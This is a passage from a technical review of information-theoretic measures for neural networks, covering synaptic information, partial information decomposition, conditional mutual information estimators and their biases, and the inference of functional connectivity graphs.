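All the measures so far treat weights as constants and activations as variables. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (Fan and Mysore, 2024) instead treats weights as variables and measures how much a weight's value reveals about the data the network has stored.

Their model is a memory network in which every neuron has a connection to every other. An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing patterns*, calls it a continuous Hopfield network. It stores N patterns, each a list of activations. The weight between neurons i and j follows the Hebbian rule, by which neurons that are active together get a stronger connection:

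w_ij = Σ x_i^k · x_j^k, summed over the patterns k = 1, …, N

The patterns are random and independent of each other. Within each pattern, the activations are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a Gaussian distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. Since the patterns are random, the weights are too, so the mutual information between a weight and a pattern is well defined.

The calculation compares two entropies. One is that of the weight when all patterns are unknown. The other is its entropy once pattern l is known, when only the sum over the remaining N − 1 patterns is still uncertain. A sum of log-normal variables has no simple distribution, but engineers who study noise in communication systems often approximate it by another log-normal variable with the same mean and variance. The entropy of a log-normal variable is μ + ln σ plus a constant, where μ and σ are the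 mean and standard deviation of its logarithm. The information is therefore

I(w_ij; pattern l) = (μ − μ′) + (ln σ − ln σ′)

The primes mark the values without pattern l. The unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

In a simple case, all patterns have the same distribution, all activations are independent, and their logarithms have a variance of 0.35 (half of ln 2). By the formula, one weight then holds 0.82 bits about each pattern if the network stores two patterns, 0.087 bits if it stores ten, and 0.007 bits if it stores a hundred. Each added pattern reduces the information the weight holds about the others. This fits the long-known limit on how many patterns such a network can recall.

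The figures are finite because only one pattern is the target and the others act as noise, as in the noisy receiver. The weight's information about all the patterns together is infinite, since the weight is an exact function of them.

For two or more weights, Fan and Mysore treat the logarithms of all the weights as jointly Gaussian. With Σ for the covariance matrix of these logarithms, the information from n weights is

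I(w; pattern l) = sum of the n differences (μ − μ′) + ½ ln|Σ| − ½ ln|Σ′|

Their main finding is that all the weights together store more about a pattern than the sum of what each stores alone. In partial information decomposition (PID), the joint information from two sources minus the sum of what each provides alone equals synergy minus redundancy (S − R). For a pair of weights, an excess therefore means that synergy exceeds redundancy, though some redundancy may still be present.

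In the simple case with two patterns, two weights that share a neuron hold 1.67 bits together by this formula, 0.03 bits more than the sum of their separate values (1.64 bits). With ten patterns, the excess is about a thousandth of a bit. Differences this small could be artifacts of the log-normal approximations. The excess may be greater for larger sets of weights or for patterns with different distributions.

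Fan and Mysore criticise the usual practice of dividing a network's total storage capacity by its number of connections, which gives every connection the same share. In their model, different weights can store different amounts. Their method does not carry over easily to today's networks. It depends on an explicit formula for the weights, and training by gradual error correction does not provide one. It also needs a distribution over possible data sets, while a trained network comes from one. Finally, it measures what a weight stores about the training data, not what its connection passes on for a new input. A weight could store a great deal about the training data even when the unit that sends signals through it is inactive.

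### The dispute over definitions

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches to PID and finds no general agreement on which is best. Each approach has some intuitively appealing properties but lacks others. Several impossibility proofs explain why researchers have not settled on one.

#### Three sources

*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proves that the two-source definition based on the minimum cannot extend to three or more sources within Williams and Beer's scheme without producing negative parts. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example where sources A and B are independent bits, source C is their XOR, and the target consists of all three.

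Any two of the sources are independent, so no single source shares information with another. But B and C together determine A, so the 1 bit that A supplies is also available from that pair. The decomposition has a separate part for information supplied by both A alone and the pair B and C, and A's bit belongs there. By the same reasoning, B's bit belongs to another part and C's to a third. These three parts add up to 3 bits, but the target has an entropy of only 2 bits, so either some other part is −1 bit or the parts don't add up to the target's entropy.

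Such trios can occur in real layers. The four-sender receiver in the discussion of conditioning sets contained exactly this one.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the flaw is in the scheme itself, which assumes that the whole equals the sum of its parts. They propose different rules for systems of three variables, in which the whole is less than the sum. They also show that no rule for adding up the parts can work in general for four or more variables, because two systems can have identical parts but different mutual information.

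#### Two sources

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, found a contradiction that needs only two sources. It involves three properties of ordinary mutual information that a decomposition should also have: its parts are never negative, relabelling a variable's values changes nothing, and redundancy follows a chain rule for the target. Under this rule, the redundancy about a target with two components is the redundancy about one component plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known.

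The four-state target is enough to show the conflict. X1 and X2 are independent bits, and the target is the pair (X1, X1 XOR X2), which simply relabels the four states of (X1, X2).

- Starting with the component X1, X2 knows nothing about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once X1 is known, source X1 has nothing more to tell, so the redundancy about the XOR is also zero. The total is 0 bits.
- Starting with the XOR, neither source alone knows anything about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once the XOR is known, either source reveals X1 completely, so they share 1 bit. The total is 1 bit.

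The result depends on the order of the components, although it should not. No definition can satisfy all three properties, and the one by Bertschinger and colleagues does not satisfy the chain rule.

A drawback of that choice is that redundancy can fall when the target becomes more detailed. Critics had already faulted I_min for this. Under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, two independent bits have 0.311 bits of redundancy about their AND but none about the full pair of bits, even though the pair determines the AND. In a network, two connections may therefore share information about a receiver's output but none about a more detailed description of the same input.

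#### Replies from users of the framework

Matthias and colleagues see their theorem as ruling out an unattainable goal and showing researchers which trade-offs remain, not as a refutation. They compare it to the proof that nobody can square the circle and to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no ranked voting system can meet a certain list of reasonable conditions. People still hold elections, and Arrow's theorem helps them choose a voting system with its limits in mind.

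Some researchers accept negative parts. Liardi and colleagues describe measures that work with single outcomes instead of averages, where a negative part is interpreted as misinformation, a signal that makes the true value of the target look less likely. Others use only two sources. Bertschinger and colleagues note that all the other variables can be treated as a single joint source, which still leaves the question of what one variable supplies beyond them. Adding variables to the joint source then never increases the measured unique information. This is the natural form for a connection, with all the other senders as the joint source, and it avoids the contradiction for three sources but not the contradiction of Matthias and colleagues.

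These replies are reasonable but limited. A particular measure can still be useful despite an impossibility theorem, but the theorem means we can't expect to find a single correct one. Any reported value for unique information should therefore state which definition it uses, just as a binned score should state its bin width.

### Conclusions that hold under any definition

Some statements about a connection need no choice of definition. The equations of Williams and Beer fix the sum U1 + S and the differences U1 − U2 and S − R. If the parts cannot be negative, they also confine the unique information to a range:

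max[0, I(Y;X1) − I(Y;X2)] ≤ U1 ≤ min[I(Y;X1), I(Y;X1|X2)]

Both ends require only ordinary mutual information and CMI. The range is sometimes a single point and sometimes very wide.

| Connection from X1 | Mutual information | CMI | Possible unique information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| XOR | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| AND | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 to 0.311 bits |
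| Four-state target | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 to 1 bit |
| Class detector | 0.918 bits | 0.667 bits | 0 to 0.667 bits |
| Gaussian sum, sender with weight 2 | 1.11 bits | 2.68 bits | 0.95 to 1.11 bits |
| Gaussian sum, sender with weight 1 | 0.16 bits | 1.73 bits | 0 to 0.16 bits |

If the CMI is zero, there is no unique information or synergy, and if the mutual information is zero, the whole CMI is synergy. Even between these extremes, a definition of unique information is sometimes unnecessary. In the last row, at least 1.57 of the weaker sender's 1.73 bits must be synergy under any definition. In the four-state example, the split between unique information and synergy depends entirely on the definition chosen.

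When one connection is compared with the rest of its layer, X2 stands for all the other senders together. They usually carry more information about the receiver than any single sender does, so the lower end of the range is normally zero. Mutual information and CMI can then show that a connection has little unique information, but they cannot prove that it has any without a specific definition of unique information.

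The conclusions are weaker still for measures that allow negative parts, because the sums and differences hold but the range no longer does. A CMI of zero could then be the sum of a positive unique part and an equally large negative synergy. The connection would still give no extra information to an observer who knows the other senders, because that follows from the CMI alone.

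## Estimating conditional mutual information from recorded activations

We have so far treated the probabilities in the scores as known. In practice, a researcher runs the network on N inputs, records the activations, and needs an estimator, a procedure that computes an approximate score from those samples.

CMI is harder to estimate than mutual information because it compares X and Y among samples with the same value of Z. For one connection in a layer of 512 neurons, Z consists of 511 activations. Even if each were only "high" or "low", there would be 2^511 possible combinations, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Almost no two images would share a combination, so there would be almost no samples to compare. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) states that if each of K variables has a range A, and the finest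 detail of their joint distribution has size a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)^K samples. Traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

All estimators assume something about the distribution, for instance that it is smooth or Gaussian. They differ in what they assume and in whether a wrong assumption makes the estimate too high or too low.

### Counting in bins

The simplest estimator sorts every activation into bins, groups the samples by their combination of bins in Z, and computes CMI from the observed frequencies. Binning changes the definition of the score, as explained earlier, and also causes an error that depends on the number of samples. A small sample of two independent variables nearly always shows some dependence by chance. Mutual information cannot be negative, so these errors do not cancel out.

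Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error for two variables. The estimated entropy of a variable with r possible values is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n) nats when there are n samples. Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and the joint entropy has the most possible values and therefore the largest error. If X has |X| values and Y has |Y|, the three errors combine to

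bias of I(X;Y) ≈ (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2n) nats

The extension to CMI takes one more step. A group with n_z samples has this bias with n = n_z, and its weight in the average is n_z/N. The group size cancels, so every group adds the same amount, however small it is. With |Z| groups, and ln 2 to convert nats to bits,

bias of I(X;Y|Z) ≈ (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1)|Z| / (2N ln 2) bits

Each additional conditioning neuron multiplies |Z| by the number of bins. The table shows the effect for ten bins and 60,000 samples. All neurons are independent and spread evenly over their bins, so the true CMI is zero in every row. The last column gives the average estimate that counting would produce.

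| Conditioning neurons | Samples per group | Bias by the formula | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 2 | 600 | 0.10 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 3 | 60 | 0.97 bits | 1.04 bits |
| 4 | 6 | 9.74 bits | 1.70 bits |
| 5 | 0.6 | 97.4 bits | 0.42 bits |

The formula assumes many samples for each combination of X and Y. With three conditioning neurons, each group has 60 samples for 100 combinations, and the approximation starts to become inaccurate. With four, the formula gives 9.74 bits, although a variable with ten values cannot carry more than 3.32 bits. The actual estimate falls again at five neurons because most samples are then alone in their group, and a group with one sample contributes zero. With the whole layer as the condition, counting would return zero for every connection.

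Bâ corrects the estimate by subtracting the formula's value and proves that this does not increase the estimate's variance for large samples. The correction works well for one or two conditioning neurons if X and Y are nearly independent, but it can make the estimate worse when they are strongly dependent. If Y is a copy of X, only 10 of the 100 combinations ever occur. The estimated information is then the estimated entropy of X, which is already too low, and subtracting the formula's value would lower it further.

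Repeating the measurement does not reveal the bias, because fresh samples would give almost the same false 0.10 bits every time. Bâ relates the bias to Wilks' theorem, under which the rescaled estimate for independent variables follows a chi-square distribution. With two conditioning neurons, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.0015 bits for the estimate.

One could instead treat the recorded inputs as the whole population, which would make the frequencies exact and leave no bias to correct. But the false 1.04 bits in the third row would then count as real, even though they describe only which images happened to be in the data set.

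### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins by adapting the size of the neighbourhood to the data. The standard one for mutual information is the KSG estimator, which takes its name from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, describes a version for CMI that Runge introduced in 2018. It works in four steps:

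1. For each sample, measure its distance to every other sample. The distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate of X, Y or Z.
2. Find the distance ε to the k-th nearest sample, for instance with k = 3.
3. Count the samples closer than ε in Z alone (n_z), in X and Z (n_xz), and in Y and Z (n_yz). The sample itself counts too.
4. Average over all samples: ψ(k) + ψ(n_z) − ψ(n_xz) − ψ(n_yz).

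The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the result is in nats. Suppose k = 3, and 200 samples are close in Z, 20 of them also in X and 15 also in Y. If X and Y were independent given Z, we would expect 20 × 15/200 = 1.5 samples to be close in both. The actual number is about twice that, which suggests roughly 1 bit of dependence. The formula gives 0.83 bits instead because ψ corrects for small counts.

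The method assumes that the distribution barely changes within a neighbourhood, which fails when Z has many dimensions. With hundreds of coordinates in Z, the largest difference between two samples nearly always lies in Z, so Z alone determines ε. The samples within ε in Z are then usually within ε in X and Y as well, so all three counts equal k and the sample contributes exactly zero. A high-dimensional Z therefore makes every connection look superfluous. The survey also reports that the variance grows with the dimension of Z and that the result is sensitive to k and to the choice of distance.

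ReLU activations also cause difficulty because the usual KSG estimator is designed for continuous variables, which almost never have tied values, and a ReLU neuron often outputs exactly zero. The survey mentions modified estimators for such mixed data.

Strong dependence is also hard to measure, even without a condition. *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation* (Gorle and Weissman, 2026) shows that the version of KSG it studies can never return more than ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1) nats from N samples. With k = 1, this ceiling is 9.4 bits for 1,000 samples and 15.3 bits for 60,000. The paper's main result concerns errors below the ceiling, for a Gaussian signal with decreasing noise whose true information I (in nats) is known. If N/e^I stays constant while both N and e^I grow, the random fluctuations of the estimate disappear but a bias remains. The bias vanishes only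 when N becomes much larger than e^I. For a true value of 10 bits, e^I is 1,024, so 1,000 samples are far too few. This matters for networks with little noise, where a connection's information can be very large.

### The estimators in MINT and SNACS

Both pruning methods need an estimator for their geometric CMI. The one in *MINT* tests whether the real data can be told apart from artificial data in which X and Y are independent given Z:

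1. Split the samples into two halves.
2. In the second half, break any direct link between X and Y by exchanging values between samples that have nearly the same Z.
3. Merge the two halves and connect all points by a minimum spanning tree, the network of lines with the smallest total length that joins every point.
4. Count the lines R that join a real point to an artificial one.
5. Compute the score 1 − R/m.

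If X and Y are independent given Z, the exchange leaves the distribution unchanged, so real and artificial points are thoroughly mixed and about half of the lines join a real point to an artificial one. If X and Y are strongly dependent, the two kinds of point lie apart and few lines join them. The score is zero under independence only if m is the number of points in each half. *MINT* defines m as the total number of samples, which would give independent filters a score of 1/2 but does not affect how filters are ranked.

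The exchange in step 2 relies on every sample having a close neighbour in Z, but in a wide layer even the nearest one may be far away. The exchange then also breaks the link between Y and Z, and the tree can register this difference as dependence between X and Y, which would make redundant connections look unique. Z also dominates the distances between points, which makes the tree less sensitive to changes in Y. The first error raises the estimate and the second lowers it, and it is hard to predict which is larger.

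The estimator in SNACS by Ganesh and colleagues is a form of counting that saves memory and time. It divides each activation by a cell width ε and rounds it down, after a random shift. A random function, called a hash, then assigns each occupied cell to one of F numbered buckets, where F is a chosen multiple of N. This is done separately for X, Y and Z. If r_ijk is the share of samples with X in bucket i, Y in bucket j and Z in bucket k, the estimate is

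Σ φ(i,j,k) · (r_ik · r_jk / r_k) · g(r_ijk · r_k / (r_ik · r_jk))

The functions φ and g are the same as in the SNACS score. The sum must include pairs of buckets that each occur with k but never together, for which g equals 1/2. If these pairs were left out, even a perfect copy would score less than 1/2.

Ganesh and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as N grows if the activations are bounded and their densities are smooth. The proof holds for a fixed number of dimensions and does not guarantee an accurate estimate with 511 conditioning filters and a few thousand images.

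Hashing also introduces an error. If Z has so many dimensions that every sample is in a different cell, plain counting returns zero. But with as many hash buckets as samples, about 63% of the samples share a bucket for Z with at least one unrelated sample. Two such samples normally differ in both X and Y, so each value of X appears with only one value of Y, as if Y were a perfect copy of X. With φ = 1, a bucket with n such samples scores (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for a pair. The average over all samples is about 0.26, whatever the network has learned. Using more buckets reduces this false dependence but brings the score closer to zero.

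### The Gaussian formula

If all activations follow a joint Gaussian distribution, their correlations determine the CMI completely. One predicts X from Z by linear regression, predicts Y from Z in the same way, and computes the correlation ρ between the two sets of prediction errors. Then

I(X;Y|Z) = −½ log2(1 − ρ²)

In the earlier example of a receiver with two senders, the senders have a correlation of 0.99 and the noise variance is 0.1. The errors then have ρ² = 0.166, and the formula gives 0.13 bits, which matches the table.

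The regression estimator handles high-dimensional conditions better than any other estimator. It needs more samples than dimensions, but not exponentially more. When the true CMI is zero, the average estimate is about 0.72/(N − d) bits, where N is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions in the condition. With 511 conditioning neurons, this is 0.0015 bits for 1,000 samples and 0.00001 bits for 60,000.

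Like ordinary correlation, the formula misses nonlinear dependence, including the full bit in XOR. It can also greatly overestimate the information. If X is 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is a copy of X, the correlation is 1 and the formula gives infinity instead of 1 bit. Venkatesh and colleagues used a Gaussian approximation for their largest network, which had five hidden layers of six neurons, because it is extremely fast. They note that it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true information.

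Abdelaleem and colleagues show that a Gaussian method can fail badly when many variables are involved. They created pairs of 500-dimensional vectors from ten Gaussian variables, so they knew the true mutual information. When the vectors were linear copies of the ten variables, the method recovered the right value. After a nonlinear network had transformed the variables, the method approximated the curved relation with linear ones, and its estimate kept rising as it added more of them.

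### Neural estimators

A neural estimator trains a second network, called a critic, to tell real pairs of X and Y from pairs made by shuffling. The critic T(x,y) outputs a number that should be high for real pairs. For any critic,

I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

Training adjusts the critic to maximize the right side. The best possible critic would reach the true value, in nats. The MINE estimator uses this formula directly. A related estimator, InfoNCE, trains the critic to pick the real partner of x from a batch of candidates. InfoNCE is more stable but cannot return more than the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

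The inequality holds for exact averages but can fail for averages over a small sample. If the critic trains too long, it memorises the training pairs and the estimate exceeds the true value. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore track the estimate on separate test data and report the training-data estimate from the point in training where the test estimate is highest.

Researchers can estimate CMI with a neural estimator in two ways. They can estimate I(Y;X,Z) and I(Y;Z) separately and subtract, or they can give the critic both real triples and triples in which samples with similar Z have swapped Y values. The first method subtracts two large numbers to find a small one. If each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.12 bits, their difference has a standard error of 0.17 bits, which is more than the CMI of 0.13 bits in the Gaussian example. Like *MINT*, the second method relies on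 close neighbours in Z.

Some newer estimators work without a critic. *FMMI* (2025) learns a flow that moves shuffled pairs until they are distributed like real ones. Shuffled pairs have an entropy of H(X) + H(Y) and real pairs have H(X,Y), so the drop in entropy is the mutual information. The method converges to the right answer if the flow is accurate and the distributions are smooth. A flow from X given Z to X given both Y and Z would in principle measure CMI without a subtraction. *MIST* (2025) trains a network on many artificial data sets with known mutual information, then uses it to estimate the mutual information in new data sets.

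### Accuracy by dimension and sample size

Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the dimension of the recorded data matters less than the number of hidden variables behind the dependence. Their experiments with InfoNCE support this:

| Data | Samples | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dimensions, 10 hidden variables | 256 | 4 bits | Close to 4 bits |
| 500 dimensions, 100 hidden variables | Up to about 100,000 | 4 bits | Only part of it |
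| 500 dimensions, 500 hidden variables | Up to about 100,000 | 4 bits | Far too low |
| Noisy MNIST images, 784 dimensions | 16,384 | 3.32 bits | 3.13 ± 0.12 bits |

The result in the first row is impressive and gives some hope for trained networks, whose activations often vary along relatively few directions. For the MNIST images, however, the method would have underestimated the information with fewer than about 4,000 samples. The images had ten classes with clear gaps between them, while the artificial data were smooth.

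*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbour, critic-based and diffusion-based estimators on a wide range of distributions and found "no universal winner". Diffusion-based estimators learn how data change as noise is gradually added. They handled high dimensions and high mutual information best, but they needed the most samples and tended to overestimate when they had too few. Nearest-neighbour estimators beat critic-based estimators in one to three dimensions, especially when the true mutual information was high, and took much less computation, but they were too slow for raw images.

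More samples reduced the critics' error, but the gain was small beyond 1,000. For single variables, with a critic of 64 hidden units, the average error of InfoNCE fell from 3.07 nats at 100 samples to 1.20 at 1,000 and 1.07 at 10,000. MINE's error fell from 1.92 to 1.41 and 1.36 at the same sample sizes. These averages combine cases with very different errors. Foresti and colleagues report that the critics were accurate with as few as 500 samples when the true information was low, but failed when it was high. KSG's error depended on k, averaging 1.80 nats on Gaussian data with k = 1 and 2.85 with k = 20.

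In the tests in *MIST*, KSG's estimates were too low in all settings with medium or high dimensionality. The pre-trained network had almost no bias except with many dimensions and few samples, where its estimates were too high. In the hardest settings, its squared error was up to a hundred times smaller than that of the competing methods. An estimator trained on artificial data should do best on similar data, and whether the activations of a trained network are similar enough is an open question.

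These experiments all measured ordinary mutual information, so their results are only an optimistic guide to estimating CMI, which requires either subtracting estimates or comparing samples that match in Z.

### Classifiers and Fano's inequality

Estimation becomes easier if the target is a label with few values. Venkatesh and colleagues train a classifier to guess a binary label M from the activations X of one or more neurons, and test it on new data. An accurate classifier proves that the activations contain information about the label. Fano's inequality turns the accuracy a into a bound. If both labels are equally frequent,

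I(M;X) ≥ 1 − H_b(1 − a)

where H_b(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. An accuracy of 50% gives a bound of 0 bits and an accuracy of 100% gives 1 bit. In between, 90% gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits, and 95% gives 1 − 0.286 = 0.71 bits.

Venkatesh and colleagues use the chain rule to estimate the CMI of neuron X1 given neuron X2. They estimate the information from both neurons together and subtract the information from X2 alone. If the classifier reaches 95% accuracy with both neurons and 90% with X2 alone, the bounds are 0.71 and 0.53 bits, and the difference is 0.18 bits.

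This difference is not a lower bound on the CMI. Both numbers may be too low, which is harmless for the first, but subtracting a second number that is too low can make the result too high. For example, if X2 reveals the label with certainty in 80% of cases and gives no hint in the rest, the best classifier is right in the first 80% and in half of the remaining 20%, so its accuracy is 90%. The estimate from this accuracy is 0.53 bits, but X2 carries 0.8 bits. If X1 settles half of the remaining cases, the accuracy rises to 95% and the information to 0.9 bits. The true CMI is therefore 0.1 bits, only slightly more than half of the estimate.

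Based on the two accuracies alone, the CMI could be anywhere from 0 to 0.47 bits. X2 provides at least 0.53 of the label's 1 bit, so X1 can add at most 0.47 bits. Classifier accuracy can therefore show that a connection adds little, but it cannot prove that the connection adds any information.

The type of classifier also matters. Venkatesh and colleagues used linear and more flexible support vector machines. The linear version did very poorly on their artificial data because the label depended on the features in a nonlinear way. On the census data, both did well and the linear one gave steadier results. A linear classifier can also make X1 appear to add a lot of information to X2 when it adds none. This happens if X2 contains the label in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can read, and X1 contains it in a form that a linear one can read.

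Sometimes a classifier becomes less accurate when given an additional neuron as input, since irrelevant input makes training harder. The estimated CMI is then negative, which the true CMI cannot be, and Venkatesh and colleagues set it to zero. This removes the negative errors but keeps the positive ones, so the average score of useless neurons ends up above zero. Their information flow measure increases this bias because it takes the highest CMI over all sets of conditioning neurons in the layer. In a layer of six, each neuron has 32 such sets, and the highest of 32 noisy estimates tends to be too high.

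### Limits for any estimator

Two theorems show that better algorithms cannot remove all of these difficulties. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that if a lower bound on mutual information holds with high confidence for every distribution, its value when computed from N samples cannot exceed the order of log N.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose X is a random whole number, Y is a copy of it, and all N recorded values of X are different. The values may come from an enormous range, which makes the mutual information very large. But N different values are also quite likely if the range contains only a few times N² numbers, and the mutual information is then little more than 2 log2 N bits. A lower bound that is valid in both cases cannot exceed the smaller value. For 60,000 samples, 2 log2 N is about 32 bits.

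This limit matters when the target is a nearly noiseless activation, but not when it is a class label with an entropy of 3.32 bits. It applies only to guarantees that make no assumptions about the data's distribution. The Gaussian formula can return any value, and that value is correct if the data are Gaussian.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2020) proves a more damaging result about testing whether the CMI between continuous variables is zero. If a test raises a false alarm in at most 5% of cases for every distribution, then it also detects real dependence in at most 5% of cases, however many samples it uses, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

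To see why, suppose X and Y are dependent given Z, and then change Z slightly so that its digits from the twentieth decimal place onwards encode X. At full precision, the new Z determines X, so Y adds nothing about X and the CMI is practically zero. But the recorded data look the same as before, so a test that correctly reports no conditional dependence for the new data must also miss the dependence in the original data.

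Trained networks come close to this situation, since a single activation at full precision can identify the image. To claim that a connection has positive CMI, a researcher must therefore assume that the activation's finest digits do not matter. The researcher makes this assumption by choosing a bin width, a noise level or a smoothness condition, and the claim depends on it.

### Checking an estimate

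Since no estimator works for all data, researchers have to test theirs on data that resemble the activations in question. The first test is to shuffle X across all samples, which makes the true CMI zero, so whatever the estimator still returns is bias. This test reveals the false 0.10 bits in the counting example. But it also breaks the link between X and Z, so it cannot show whether the estimator handles redundancy between them correctly. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* describes local permutation, which keeps that link by exchanging values of X only between samples with similar Z. It is the better test for CMI, as long as similar samples exist. If the true CMI were zero, the real score would be higher than the scores from all 99 such shuffles only about 1% of the time.

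A direct test of whether an estimator detects redundancy is to replace a neuron with two identical copies, each with outgoing weights half as large as the original's. The network still computes the same function, but each copy now has a true CMI of zero given the other. An estimator that gives the copies a clearly positive score is not using all the information in the conditioning variable Z. Hash collisions or coarse bins for Z could cause this.

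An estimator that always returns zero would pass both tests, and a nearest-neighbour estimator comes close to this when the condition includes very many variables. The estimator should therefore also be tested on data with a known positive CMI, such as Gaussian data. The receiver with two senders, a correlation of 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.1 has a CMI of 0.77 bits. Adding irrelevant Gaussian variables to the condition leaves this value unchanged, so one can add as many as the real layer has neurons and check whether the estimate stays at 0.77. Cubing some of the variables makes the relation nonlinear but also leaves the true value unchanged, because cubing is invertible. The test should use as many samples as the real measurement.

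The last check is to vary the number of samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues divide the data at random into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, estimate the information in each part, and plot the average against γ. If the points lie on a straight line, the researchers extend it to γ = 0, which corresponds to infinitely many samples. They report that no reliable estimate is possible if the points curve. The scatter between the parts also provides an error margin.

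The counting example, where the true value is zero, shows why two points are not enough. With two conditioning neurons, halving the data doubles the estimate from about 0.10 to 0.20 bits, and a line through the two points correctly extrapolates to almost zero for infinitely many samples. With three, the estimate rises from 1.04 to about 1.5 bits, and the line extrapolates to near 0.5 bits. With four, halving the data lowers the estimate from 1.70 to 1.31 bits, so the line extrapolates to 2.1 bits.

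## Inferring a map of functional connectivity

To see how signals pass through a whole network, researchers score the dependence between many pairs of neurons and draw a graph that links the dependent pairs. Errors in the scores lead to errors in the graph. Even if the scores are accurate, a link may not show a direct connection, because two neurons may be dependent only through a third.

### From scores to a graph

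The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the pairs of neurons to score.
2. Score each pair from the recorded activations.
3. Compare each score with scores from shuffled data.
4. Correct for the number of pairs.
5. Compare the resulting graph with the actual weights.

A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons has 18,336 pairs of hidden neurons, 8,192 of which are joined by a weight. Scoring only those pairs keeps the map from linking neurons that have no direct connection, but the map then can't show groups of neurons that act together without direct weights.

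For still images, one estimates how often chance alone would produce a given score by shuffling a neuron's activations across the images. Shuffling a time series would also destroy the neuron's own pattern over time, so researchers often use a circular shift instead, which moves the whole series by a random amount and wraps the end around to the front. Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya (2017), in *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data*, review such tests for recordings of living neurons. Testing a CMI score requires the local permutation described earlier, which preserves the link between X and Z.

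The fourth step is necessary because, at a 5% false alarm rate, about 917 of the 18,336 pairs would pass the test even if none were dependent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, so each link needs a probability below 0.0000027. Establishing a probability that low by shuffling alone would take more than 366,000 shuffles per pair. It takes less computation to shuffle all neurons at once, record the highest score in the network, repeat this several hundred times, and keep only the links that score higher than 95% of these maxima. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient, since it limits the expected share of false links in the map instead of the chance of having any.

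A weak link can pass the test if there are enough samples. With 40,000 independent samples, a correlation of 0.02 is four standard errors above zero, but for Gaussian variables it corresponds to only 0.0003 bits of mutual information. Neurons in a trained network all respond to the same input, so with enough data almost every pair may pass. A useful map should therefore also require a minimum link strength.

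The comparison with the weights uses two measures. Recall is the share of real connections that the map contains, and precision is the share of links in the map that are real connections. Suppose 256 of 4,096 possible connections exist, and a method finds all of them but also marks 5% of the other pairs. The map then has 192 false links and a precision of only 57%, even though the false alarm rate is just 5%. Magrans de Abril and colleagues describe the same problem with the widely used ROC curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate.

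### Why pairwise scores draw false links

Take a chain of Gaussian neurons, A→B→C, in which each neuron has a correlation of 0.8 with the next. The correlation between A and C is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so their mutual information is

I(A;C) = −½ log2(1 − 0.64²) = 0.38 bits

A pairwise map therefore links A to C, although no weight joins them. Once B is known, A and C have no correlation left:

0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0

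The CMI is zero, and the false link disappears.

A higher threshold would not solve the problem. It would remove the link between A and C in this chain and keep the real links, which have 0.74 bits. But a real connection elsewhere with a correlation of 0.6 has only 0.32 bits, so the same threshold would remove it too.

If B instead drives both A and C, again with correlations of 0.8, all three correlations are the same as in the chain. The mutual information between A and C is therefore still 0.38 bits, and the CMI is still zero. The joint distributions are identical, so we can't distinguish the two wirings using any score computed from these activations. In an artificial network, we can distinguish them by the known order of the layers.

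XOR causes the opposite error in a pairwise map, which shows no links. Conditioning on the third neuron reveals both real links but also adds a false one between the two senders, because each sender determines the other once the receiver's value is known.

| Arrangement | Pair | Direct connection? | Mutual information | CMI given the third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A→B→C | A and B | Yes | 0.74 bits | 0.36 bits |
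| Chain A→B→C | A and C | No | 0.38 bits | 0 bits |
| B drives A and C | A and C | No | 0.38 bits | 0 bits |
| XOR | Sender and receiver | Yes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| XOR | The two senders | No | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Conditioning every pair on all other neurons is therefore wrong. For a connection in a plain feedforward network, the right neurons to condition on are the others in the sender's layer, since every influence on the receiver passes through that layer. Those neurons must also be recorded accurately. In the chain, A and C still share 0.05 bits after conditioning on a noisy copy of B that has a correlation of 0.9 with B. Recordings of living tissue miss most of the relevant neurons, which Magrans de Abril and colleagues list as a major cause of false links.

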